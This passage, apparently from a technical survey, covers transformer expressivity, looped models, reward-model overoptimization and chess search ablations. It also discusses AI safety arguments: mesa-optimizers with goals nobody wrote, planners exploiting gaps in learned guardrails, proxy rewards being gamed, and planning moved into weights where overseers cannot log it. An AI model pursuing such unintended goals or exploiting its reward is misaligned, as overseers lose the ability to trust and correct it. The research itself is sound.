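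The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most logarithmic precision, meaning their length in bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. It also assumes that the model answers without reading any of its own output. Like the planning result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the theorem concerns solving every case exactly, so a transformer could still solve all the small cases.

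Writing text before the answer removes one of those restrictions. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much power a model gains from a given number of written tokens, where n is the length of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best: nothing beyond what a program with logarithmic memory can do |
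| About n | Any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and switches between a fixed set of states |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows depend on extra assumptions. Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, must divide its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignore the current one. The model must also use a slightly more flexible form of normalization (the rescaling of numbers between layers) than the standard one. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

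Repeating layers is another way to add steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer which repeats a block of layers about log n times on an input of length n can simulate any finite-state machine and decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length. A chain of thought would need more than about log n tokens for the same problems. So few repetitions are enough because the network can combine neighbouring pieces of the input in pairs. Each round halves the number of pieces, so 1,024 pieces take ten rounds.

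The same paper applies its results to real model sizes. In principle, a transformer with 32 layers can handle any finite-state machine on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and connectivity in graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures are 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. These figures assume the best possible weights, but they show that the depth limit offers little protection in practice. For some kinds of multistep reasoning, a large model could handle every case it will ever encounter in one pass, without writing anything down.

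Looping can't fully replace chain of thought. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with blank extra tokens as workspace, and a number of loops that grows as a power of log n, can solve exactly the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Under standard conjectures, chain of thought can solve more, because some problems seem to need a long series of steps that parallel work can't shorten. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), results of this type still hold when the kind of attention or the width of the model changes, so they probably don't depend on one convenient definition of a transformer.

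### The mechanism of recurrent depth

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, give the basic design in three lines:

h₀ = P(x)

h_{r+1} = F(h_r), repeated R times

ŷ = G(h_R)

P turns the input text x into a hidden state h₀, which is a list of numbers for each token. F is a block of layers that runs R times with the same weights. G then converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small language model that runs its 22 layers twice and so has an effective depth of 44.

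Other designs loop many more times. Huginn, the language model that Geiping and colleagues trained, repeats a block of four layers and has separate layers for input and output. Every loop also receives a representation of the original input. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn improved on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops, or 200 layers in the repeated block alone.

A model that writes a chain of thought chooses one token at the end of each pass and discards everything else in its final state. A looped model instead passes the whole state to the next round. That state can hold several half-finished possibilities at once, none of which needs to correspond to a word. Huginn's training also scores only the final round's prediction, so it doesn't push the earlier states to resemble predictions.

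Some methods train a model's intermediate states to predict text. Le and colleagues describe Ouro, a looped language model that learns to predict the next token after every round, and RELAY, a method that trains successive states to predict the successive steps of a written solution. Engineers can decode such states more easily, but a state that predicts a reasoning step may also contain much other information.

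Reinforcement learning can also train the hidden rounds. The RLTT method uses the reward for a finished answer to train the predictions from every round, while the standard method trains only the last. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it raised an Ouro model's accuracy from 71.6% to 86.0% with the same limit on written tokens. Developers can therefore train hidden computation on outcomes, as they do with a chain of thought, without needing examples of good reasoning.

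Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*. They inserted one hidden "thought token" after each ordinary token in models that carry a hidden state from one token to the next. In networks of 16 and 20 layers, this recovered 67% and 81% of the improvement from doubling the number of layers, with about 48% fewer parameters (learned weights).

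Millidge argued that it is quite hard for a powerful search to form inside a network whose forward pass has a fixed length and no recurrence or support for branching. Looped models, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, add recurrence but not branching, and the repeated block could just as easily refine one answer as compare several. Researchers would need to experiment on the models' internals to find out what the extra rounds do. People disagree about how much this should worry overseers.

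### When extra loops help and when they do damage

Looping saves parameters but not computation, since running one block four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops to measure how much looping helps. They found that a block run r times is worth about r^0.46 different blocks, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks but take the computation of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

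However, a network that is worse at predicting text can still be better at reasoning. Le and colleagues cite a comparison between a looped network, which runs a 12-layer block twice, and an ordinary 24-layer network, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped network was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better), but better at mathematical word problems, scoring 34.3 against 29.3. Separate layers seem to help a network store more knowledge, while repetition seems to help it apply one operation several times. If that pattern holds, looping should help planning more than Schwethelm and colleagues' figures suggest.

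More rounds can also ruin a correct answer. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied this in TRM, a small looped network that solves Sudoku puzzles. They decoded its board after every update. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates (468 layers) and fell to 58.1% by 72 updates (1,872 layers). After solving a puzzle, TRM typically settled for a few updates, then began changing the board again. Within 36 updates, it had lost 19.7% of its solutions.

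Li and colleagues call this latent overthinking. They trace it to the usual rule for looping, in which each new state completely replaces the last, so one bad update can overwrite correct work. Their alternative, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards each new state:

h_t = h_{t−1} + γ_t (z_t − h_{t−1})

Here z_t is the block's proposed state and γ_t is the fraction of the change that the network applies. AlphaZero's backup rule has the same form, with Q in place of h, v in place of z, and 1/(N + 1) in place of γ. In tree search the fraction depends only on the number of visits, whereas InfiLoop learns to set it from the proposed state. InfiLoop's fraction averaged about 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved and jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the solution.

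In the same comparison, InfiLoop kept its solution to every puzzle it had solved. Its accuracy also rose slowly with more computation, from 90.9% at 1,872 layers to 92.7% at 24,960, about 13 times as many layers.

Sudoku is a convenient test because every puzzle has one right answer and a program can check it. There is less evidence about language. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) traced the hidden states of a looped model on one mathematics problem, one science question and one factual question. The state changed a lot in the first round and kept drifting in later ones, and the paper describes answers that went from correct to wrong. Three questions are too few to show how often this happens, but the fault is well known. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) credits Bansal and colleagues with describing it in recurrent networks in 2022.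 They prevented it by giving the network the original problem again in each round and training it to continue from intermediate states.

Operators can set the number of loops, as they can set the number of simulations in a tree search, but a higher setting may make the answer worse. Decoding the state after every loop would at least show when an answer changed, as it did for Li and colleagues' Sudoku boards. In a language model, the same method gives the token the model would have written after each loop, but not the reasons for a change or the alternatives the model evaluated.

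## Arguments over which kind of planner is safer

Some people expect trouble from programs that search hard for the best plan, because the search may find one nobody anticipated. Others worry more about networks whose goals nobody can inspect. Most well-known arguments predate reasoning models and looped language models, and some of their premises no longer hold.

### Distance from past behaviour

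Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats tree search and amortized planning as differing in safety. Millidge calls a system a direct optimizer if it works out the best response to each new situation on the spot. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it has done before. A chess program that has castled in every game so far will give up its queen in the next if a deeper search gives that move a higher score, so its past games are a poor guide to its future ones.

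With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best possible solution, whereas an amortized system would match the mix of solutions in its training data more exactly. If dangerous behaviour is very rare in that data, extra computing power should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes badly. Millidge also expects amortized systems to make fewer sudden jumps in ability, because they need a lot of data and improve along fairly predictable curves.

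To illustrate the limit, Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data includes no such book, so a better model would more closely imitate what people today might guess the book contains.

The example works for a model that only imitates a fixed set of texts. Under reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own successful attempts, which may be unlike anything a person has written. One reader replied to Millidge that developers with unlimited computing power would use it to generate more experience. The training data could then also contain the harmful solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and removing them might be as hard as keeping them out of a search. Models show some signs of moving beyond their data. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent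 critic of language models, told an audience in Seoul that today's AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. In those fields, a program can often check the answer, so training can reward a correct solution that no one has seen before.

Millidge's argument also assumes that an amortized network doesn't contain a powerful search. This assumption is based on the fixed, unrepeated forward pass of the networks of the time, and Millidge warns that new architectures could change this. Looped models have since added the repetition that a search needs, but not the branching. Another reader doubted the assumption even for ordinary networks, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a search requires.

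Long written reasoning weakens the premise further. Millidge recognised that a search could also form across several forward passes if earlier ones left information for later ones. In ordinary text generation, the model would have to hide that information in its wording, which seemed hard to learn. A reasoning model has a scratch-pad for passing that information along. It can write down an option, reject it and return to another, which gives it both repetition and branching.

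Millidge's case is therefore strongest for a model that learned from fixed data and answers in one pass, and much weaker for an agent that learned by trial and error and thinks for an hour before acting. Such an agent may still stay close to familiar behaviour, but its architecture gives little reason to expect that.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

A search that forms by itself during training may be more dangerous than one that a programmer wrote. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible network weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer.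 Programmers choose the training objective, but nobody writes the network's own objective, which is whatever training kept because it did well on the training tasks.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. AlphaZero's definition of a win, by contrast, is a rule in its code that anyone can read before the program plays a game.

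Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a search at all. They assume that training settles on the value of x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization effort that training can supply, and N is the number of situations that each need a completely different response. The network puts effort x into searching in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build a network that can search that hard. The remaining training effort, P − f(x), is split among ready-made responses to the N situations.

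One more unit of search is worth adding if it takes less effort than N units of training, where N is the number of situations the system faces. Suppose it takes as much effort as 1,000 units of training. With 100 situations, the same effort spent on ready-made responses would give each situation 10 units, so training is the better use of effort. With 10,000 situations, each would get only 0.1 units, so search is better. Language models face an enormous variety of requests, which on this model should favour search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are questionable, and one of them is plainly false for language models, since many requests have similar solutions.

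Their second reason is that a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general procedure for solving mazes, for example, takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. They also expect memory and recurrence to make learned search more likely, and a penalty on computing time to make it less likely. But such a penalty also encourages a network to pursue stand-ins for the intended goal that are quick to compute.

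Their paper suggests that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Ruoss and colleagues' network later reached a grandmaster-level rating without a programmed search, and researchers have found look-ahead inside some game-playing networks. These findings fall far short of showing that a network compares plans by an objective of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues propose building in a search algorithm, such as Monte Carlo tree search, as a partial remedy. Learning another search would then improve the network's performance less, and designers could train the built-in search's objective directly. AlphaZero comes close to this design, since its value network learns to predict the results of games. But training data can't fully determine what a learned objective will do in unfamiliar situations. For example, some Go programs misjudge rings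 of stones.

The argument's proponents acknowledge in a footnote that they don't know whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent goal, or whether search is enough to make it do so. One person replying to Millidge likewise points out that an agent can act as though it were pursuing a goal when it is only applying habits that earned rewards in training. Evidence that a language model contains no search would therefore not show that its behaviour is safe. A written goal may also be the wrong one, but people can criticise it before the system acts.

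### Guardrails written as costs

LeCun wants to keep the programmed search and extend it from games to the real world. Slides that LeCun (2024) presented at Harvard call for AI systems that are "controllable & safe" by design instead of by fine-tuning. In this approach, a learned world model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and an optimization procedure looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, describes planning action sequences "subject to safety guardrails". In simplified form, the system chooses the actions a that minimise

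C_task(ŝ) + C_guard(ŝ)

where ŝ is the series of future states the world model predicts, C_task measures how far they fall short of the goal, and C_guard adds a penalty when they break a safety rule. For a kitchen robot, C_guard might be very high whenever a moving knife comes within half a metre of a person.

The attraction is that the safety rules would also apply in unusual situations. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss how developers fine-tune language models on common questions but leave a long tail of unusual ones, on which a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly give a nonsensical answer. Refusals learned by fine-tuning could fail in the same way. The robot's program would check every plan it considered against the knife rule, even in kitchens unlike any in its training. Its operators could also raise the penalty without retraining the rest of the system.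 Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports LeCun's view that such systems would be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make aircraft safe.

Some of LeCun's contrast with language models is out of date. Digital Watch reports the claim that language models use a fixed amount of computation for every response, but reasoning models can write thousands of extra tokens on a hard problem. LeCun and Manyika do discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the one a separate network rates highest, which LeCun considers a very primitive form of search. In Seoul, LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. If so, the dispute is about how reliably each method works.

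A cost function can be as hard to get right as a refusal. A robot can easily calculate how far a knife is from people if it has everyone's position, but "do not mislead the customer" would need a trained network to recognise violations. That network will make mistakes, and a planner that minimises cost will tend to select bad plans that the network has wrongly given a low cost. If one possible plan in ten is harmful and the guardrail catches 99.9% of harmful plans, a planner that compares ten plans will hardly ever find a harmful one that carries no penalty, but a planner that compares a million will find about 100. If breaking the rule saves time or money, the plan with the lowest cost could easily be one of them.

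The world model can also fail by predicting a harmless result for a dangerous action. Like MuZero's, it is likely to be least accurate for unfamiliar actions, and a planner searching for an unusually low-cost plan may well choose them. The researcher Steven Byrnes argued that LeCun's architecture has an unsolved alignment problem. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* is a more hopeful response, but it proposes changes to the architecture rather than defending the original design. LeCun's approach gives engineers a definite place to put a constraint, but no method for writing one that holds up when a capable optimizer searches for the lowest-cost plan.

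### How optimization wears out a learned score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they compared two ways of optimizing against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Best-of-n sampling is a small explicit search in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model to write high-scoring answers on the first attempt, so most of the computation happens once, in training, instead of being repeated for each answer.

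Gao and colleagues found human ratings too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as imperfect proxies. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

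At first both scores rose. With more optimization the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score turned and fell, which is over-optimization. They described the gold score R with two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized system and the original language model. Each method has its own values of α, which reflects the initial gain, and β, which reflects the damage from over-optimization. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning formula falls more gently after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000.

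These curves seem to favour the amortized method, and a reader of Millidge's essay cited the different formulas as evidence of a meaningful difference between the two kinds of optimization. But Gao and colleagues warn against using this distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement in score. Even at n = 60,000, best-of-n gives a divergence of only about 10 (in natural-logarithm units). When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak. The experiment gives little reason to think either method is safer in general.

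If the proxy score were the true score plus random noise, with the true score and the noise normally distributed and equally variable, half of any apparent improvement would be real. The true score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so simple noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization but over-optimized about as much, and a penalty for moving away from the original model had roughly the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

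These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference comparisons without building a separate reward model. These methods still over-optimized, even without an explicit score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted their results when GPT-4's preferences were used as the gold score.

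Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the effect to the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far the optimized model may diverge from the original. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes this a severe limit. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%.

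They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. In their mathematical model, which treats the true scores of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, the upper limit applies to every way of using the comparisons. If real preferences behave similarly, the quality of the evidence about what people want matters more than whether a system uses it in search or in training.

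### Redirecting a learned search

If training does produce a search with the wrong goal, researchers might be able to change the goal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that the network contains a general search process that can take different goals as input, and that it has an internal concept corresponding to something people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find both, then connect the search to that concept.

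If the method worked, people could set the network's objective directly, which would remove the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because someone still has to choose the target, and giving such a system a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Even in AlphaZero, where the search is as separate as possible, a new score for draws doesn't take full effect until someone retrains the value network. A commenter on Wentworth's post makes a similar point about Stockfish. If its operators wanted it to maximize its pawns at some point in the game, the search code would still run, but its specialized shortcuts for judging who is winning would be little use, and the operators would probably have to recompute its tables of solved endgames.

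Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the related objection that a model capable of 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the work is in choosing which plans to consider. Redirecting the part that scores plans doesn't change that choice. In the castling example, the search reached the knight sacrifice late because the move had a low prior, and a new scoring rule wouldn't have made the search reach it sooner.

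Wentworth replied that many shortcuts serve almost any goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps a search reach any destination. People also apply the same general abilities to very different jobs. Wentworth's example was a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Researchers would need to replace only the top-level goal, because the search would work out new subgoals from it. Shah accepted that this could work for a system built that way, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

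The target may be just as hard to locate. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a model's concept of what people care about could be very fuzzy even if it exists, because a system trained to predict text or win rewards needs that concept only in enough detail to do its task. Wentworth's proposal looks more promising the more a planner relies on general search rather than on habits learned for particular tasks. It is uncertain where today's language models fall on that range, but they learn many such habits in training.

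### AlphaGo Zero as a model for oversight

Paul Christiano drew a more hopeful lesson from game programs in his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead improves by alternating between searching and training its network to imitate the search. Christiano suggests keeping this loop but replacing tree search with some way of making a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

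For a question-answering model, that might mean breaking a hard question into parts, asking the model each part separately and combining the answers. It might also mean letting the model think for longer. Christiano calls this step amplification. Developers would then train the model to give the improved answers directly, a step called distillation, and repeat the process. At each stage, the amplified version is more capable than the model learning from it, so people could use it to oversee that model.

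Christiano does not think tree search itself would work here, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. A strong search would exploit whatever the goal left out. Thinking for longer might preserve alignment, but this depends heavily on the starting model already wanting to be aligned in some sense. The proposal also needs care in how its parts fit together, since a hundred well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful plan if none of them sees all of it.

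Commenters on the post saw distillation as the harder step to make safe. A network that imitates the amplified system might give the same answers for different reasons, much as the maze agent could learn to seek red things. An overseer could at least test for this by running the slow, amplified process on new questions, as a chess engineer can rerun a search, and comparing its answers with the network's, which would catch differences on those questions.

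Unlike most tasks, Go also has rules that decide a winner in every simulated game, even if both players blunder. The result doesn't depend on the program's judgement, so it keeps correcting that judgement. A model that improves its answers by consulting copies of itself may have no such check and could become more confident in a mistake the copies share. A reply in the discussion agrees that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than the general method.

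The method could also be slow. One commenter guessed how much longer OpenAI would take to build general AI with a narrow version of the method than by working as fast as possible without regard for safety. They gave a 5% chance that the safer project would take at most twice as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. These are personal guesses from before reasoning models existed, but a long delay would be a practical weakness, because a safe method won't help much if competitors can do without it.

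### The facts in dispute

People can accept the logic of all five arguments and still disagree about which planner is safer, because they expect different answers to factual questions.

| Factual question | What follows if the answer is yes | What follows if it is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model stay close to familiar behaviour when it gets more loops or a longer chain of thought? | Millidge's reassurance survives the newer designs | Extra thinking time is a source of risk, as it is for a direct optimizer |
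| Do trained networks compare plans using a goal of their own? | The danger Hubinger and colleagues describe is real, and there may be a search to redirect | Retargeting has nothing to act on, though learned habits can still be harmful |
| Can a learned search take a new goal without retraining the parts that propose and judge plans? | Wentworth's method could work with good enough interpretability tools | Changing the goal means retraining much of the network |
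| Do learned costs and values stay accurate on the plans that an optimizer picks out? | Guardrails written as costs can constrain a strong planner | A stronger planner gets better at finding the gaps in its guardrails |
| Does a model keep the same aims when it thinks for longer and when it learns from the results? | Christiano's loop could extend oversight to more capable systems | Each round can add errors that the next one builds on |

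## Playing strength with the search switched off

Experimenters measure how much of a search a chess network can absorb by having the same network play with and without its tree search. A large drop in strength without the search shows that the network's play depends on it. If strength barely changes, the network can find much the same moves without producing a search log that people can read.

### ChessBench

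ChessBench, a dataset by Ruoss and colleagues, contains 10 million games with about 530 million positions. Stockfish scored 15.3 billion moves from these positions, with 50 milliseconds for each. The largest transformer trained on the dataset has 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

Every pair of programs then played 400 games in a tournament. The field included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. One played the policy network's top move, another used only the value network, and the third ran a search of 400 simulations.

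| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| ChessBench transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

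Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. With a 566-point gap, Leela's policy network alone should score about 4% of the points against the same engine with search on. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate, and should score about 9% against it. Increasing the transformer from 136 million to 270 million parameters raised its rating by only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap.

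A few of the transformer's moves also relied on search. The transformer gives a mate in three and a mate in five the same top score, so it can keep moving in a won position without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

### Why one network has several ratings

Elo measures differences within a group of players who play one another, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged. The tournament scale in the table takes its zero point from games against other programs, which most people on Lichess rarely play. The transformer's 2895 against people on Lichess therefore can't be compared directly with the 2299 in the table.

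Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the gap. People often resign lost games, whereas programs play on, so the transformer can still fail to win. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks "master" rather than "grandmaster". They point out that online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. The comparisons with search on and off don't depend on the label, because they come from a single tournament.

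### Scoring every move is a one-step search

Only the two policy-alone entries choose a move in a single forward pass. AlphaZero's value-alone version makes each legal move on an internal board, evaluates the position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The ChessBench transformer scores each move without seeing the resulting board, but a program still has to list the moves, run the network about 30 times, and compare the scores. This is explicit search one move deep, and it leaves a log of about 30 scores.

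Looking one move ahead in this way added 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. The networks' policy and value outputs learned from different targets, so the extra step may not explain the whole gain. Deeper search brought most of the benefit, with 400 simulations adding another 440 points for Leela and 478 for AlphaZero.

### Stronger networks in 2026

A newer design beats the ChessBench transformer using one pass per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the 64 squares as a token and lets the network adjust how strongly squares influence each other according to the position. A version with 191 million parameters learned from games that Leela played against itself with search. Playing its top move from a single pass, this version reached a rating of 2374, on a scale that fixes the ChessBench transformer at 2299. It needed 7.6 billion arithmetic operations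 per move, against 427 billion for the older network. Scoring every legal move raised its rating to 2466.

Without search, the new network is still rated roughly 400 points below the 2858 of Leela's older network with search, although the two figures come from different tournaments. Putting the new network into the full Leela engine raised the engine's strength by more than 100 points, and versions of Leela with such networks later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The better network therefore improved the results of search but did not make search unnecessary.

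Miłosz and colleagues retrained the released Chessformer, a Leela network, without search. Their method, prior-directed exploration, penalizes the network for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. The best version gained about 17 points (±8), winning 361 games against the original, losing 321 and drawing 318. They warn that picking the best of many training runs probably exaggerates the gain. Two years of work since ChessBench have improved play without search, but a large gap remains.

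### Trading training for search

Developers can also replace search with training fairly predictably. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using a 64-node search during training. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes when the networks played on the largest board.

For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could use about 15 times less computation during play and remain equally strong. If every node takes the same amount of computation, cutting a search from 225 nodes to one without losing strength would take about 100 times as much training computation. Further training can't shorten the search any more, because a search must have at least one node.

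Jones had expected that a given gain in strength would take much less computation during play than in training, since a search has to solve only the current position while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But the cost of training is spread over every later move, so a developer whose system will make billions of decisions has a financial reason to move planning out of the search, where people can log it, and into the weights.

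The exact exchange rate between training and search computation may not hold elsewhere. Hex on these boards is small enough for perfect play, which Jones's program reached on the 9×9 board after about three hours of training on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros showing that strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. That doesn't establish that the exchange rate is the same in those games.

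Switching off the tree search lowers Leela's rating by hundreds of Elo points today, but a later network could recover some of that strength without leaving any more of a log than the current one. An operator who limits search to keep a program weak should therefore test it again after every round of training.

### Search around a language model, and search written by it

General language models had little success at chess in the early comparisons. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without search, and it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. They left out GPT-4 because Nicholas Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves. Both models predate reasoning models, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

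A model with a language-model architecture can play very well if it is trained on games. For *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on written records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position as text, the model can list the legal moves, estimate their values and write out the board after a move. The researchers then added search in two ways.

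In external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at each new position. For chess, the model also applies the rules, so the program never consults a game engine. MuZero works similarly, but its tree contains lists of numbers, while this one contains written boards that anyone can check against the rules. Even on randomly generated positions unlike those in normal games, the model updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time.

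On a scale calibrated against Stockfish, the model's rating rose from 2923 without a tree to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. The model without a tree already scores many moves in one response, so its 2923 isn't a pure policy rating. The scale also favors the versions that search, because it is based on fast chess, which they would be too slow to play.

In internal search, the model searches the tree itself, without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained the model, using values from Stockfish, to write out a small minimax tree as text and then name its move. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how deep to search. Larger trees made the model stronger. In one example, its first estimates favoured the wrong move, but it chose the only winning move after writing out the three most promising lines one step further.

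The record of an external search, such as AlphaZero's, contains the whole reason for selecting the move. An overseer doesn't have that guarantee with internal search, because the model writes both the tree and the choice. Schultz and colleagues found that the model's trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but the values in a correctly shaped tree may not have determined the move that follows.

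Neither method is easy to apply to ordinary conversation. Stockfish can score a chess position, but Schultz and colleagues consider it an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### Models trained on written search traces

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate complete searches, including the dead ends. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs produced 500,000 written attempts, about 57% of which reached the target. A model trained on these attempts solved 51.27% of new problems. An otherwise identical model trained only on correct, efficient solutions solved 25.73%, although it had seen more correct answers.

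The first model didn't copy any one of the 12 search strategies in its training data. The positions it visited overlapped with those visited by each strategy by 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. After further training that rewarded correct answers, models of this kind solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, worked with A-star, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. At each step, A-star expands the position n with the lowest value of

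f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching the position from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains. They recorded every position that the algorithm added to its list or finished with, and trained transformers to write this record before giving a plan. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

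A model with 45 million parameters found the best plan for 90.8% of test puzzles when it wrote a search first, and for 86.8% when it learned to write only the plan. Lehnert and colleagues then had the model write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that led to a best plan, and retrained the model on these. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found the best plan for 93.7% of puzzles, with searches that were on average 26.8% shorter than A-star's.

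Searchformer no longer follows A-star because of the pressure to keep its record brief. An engineer who knows the original algorithm therefore can't assume that each line of the record still has the same meaning.

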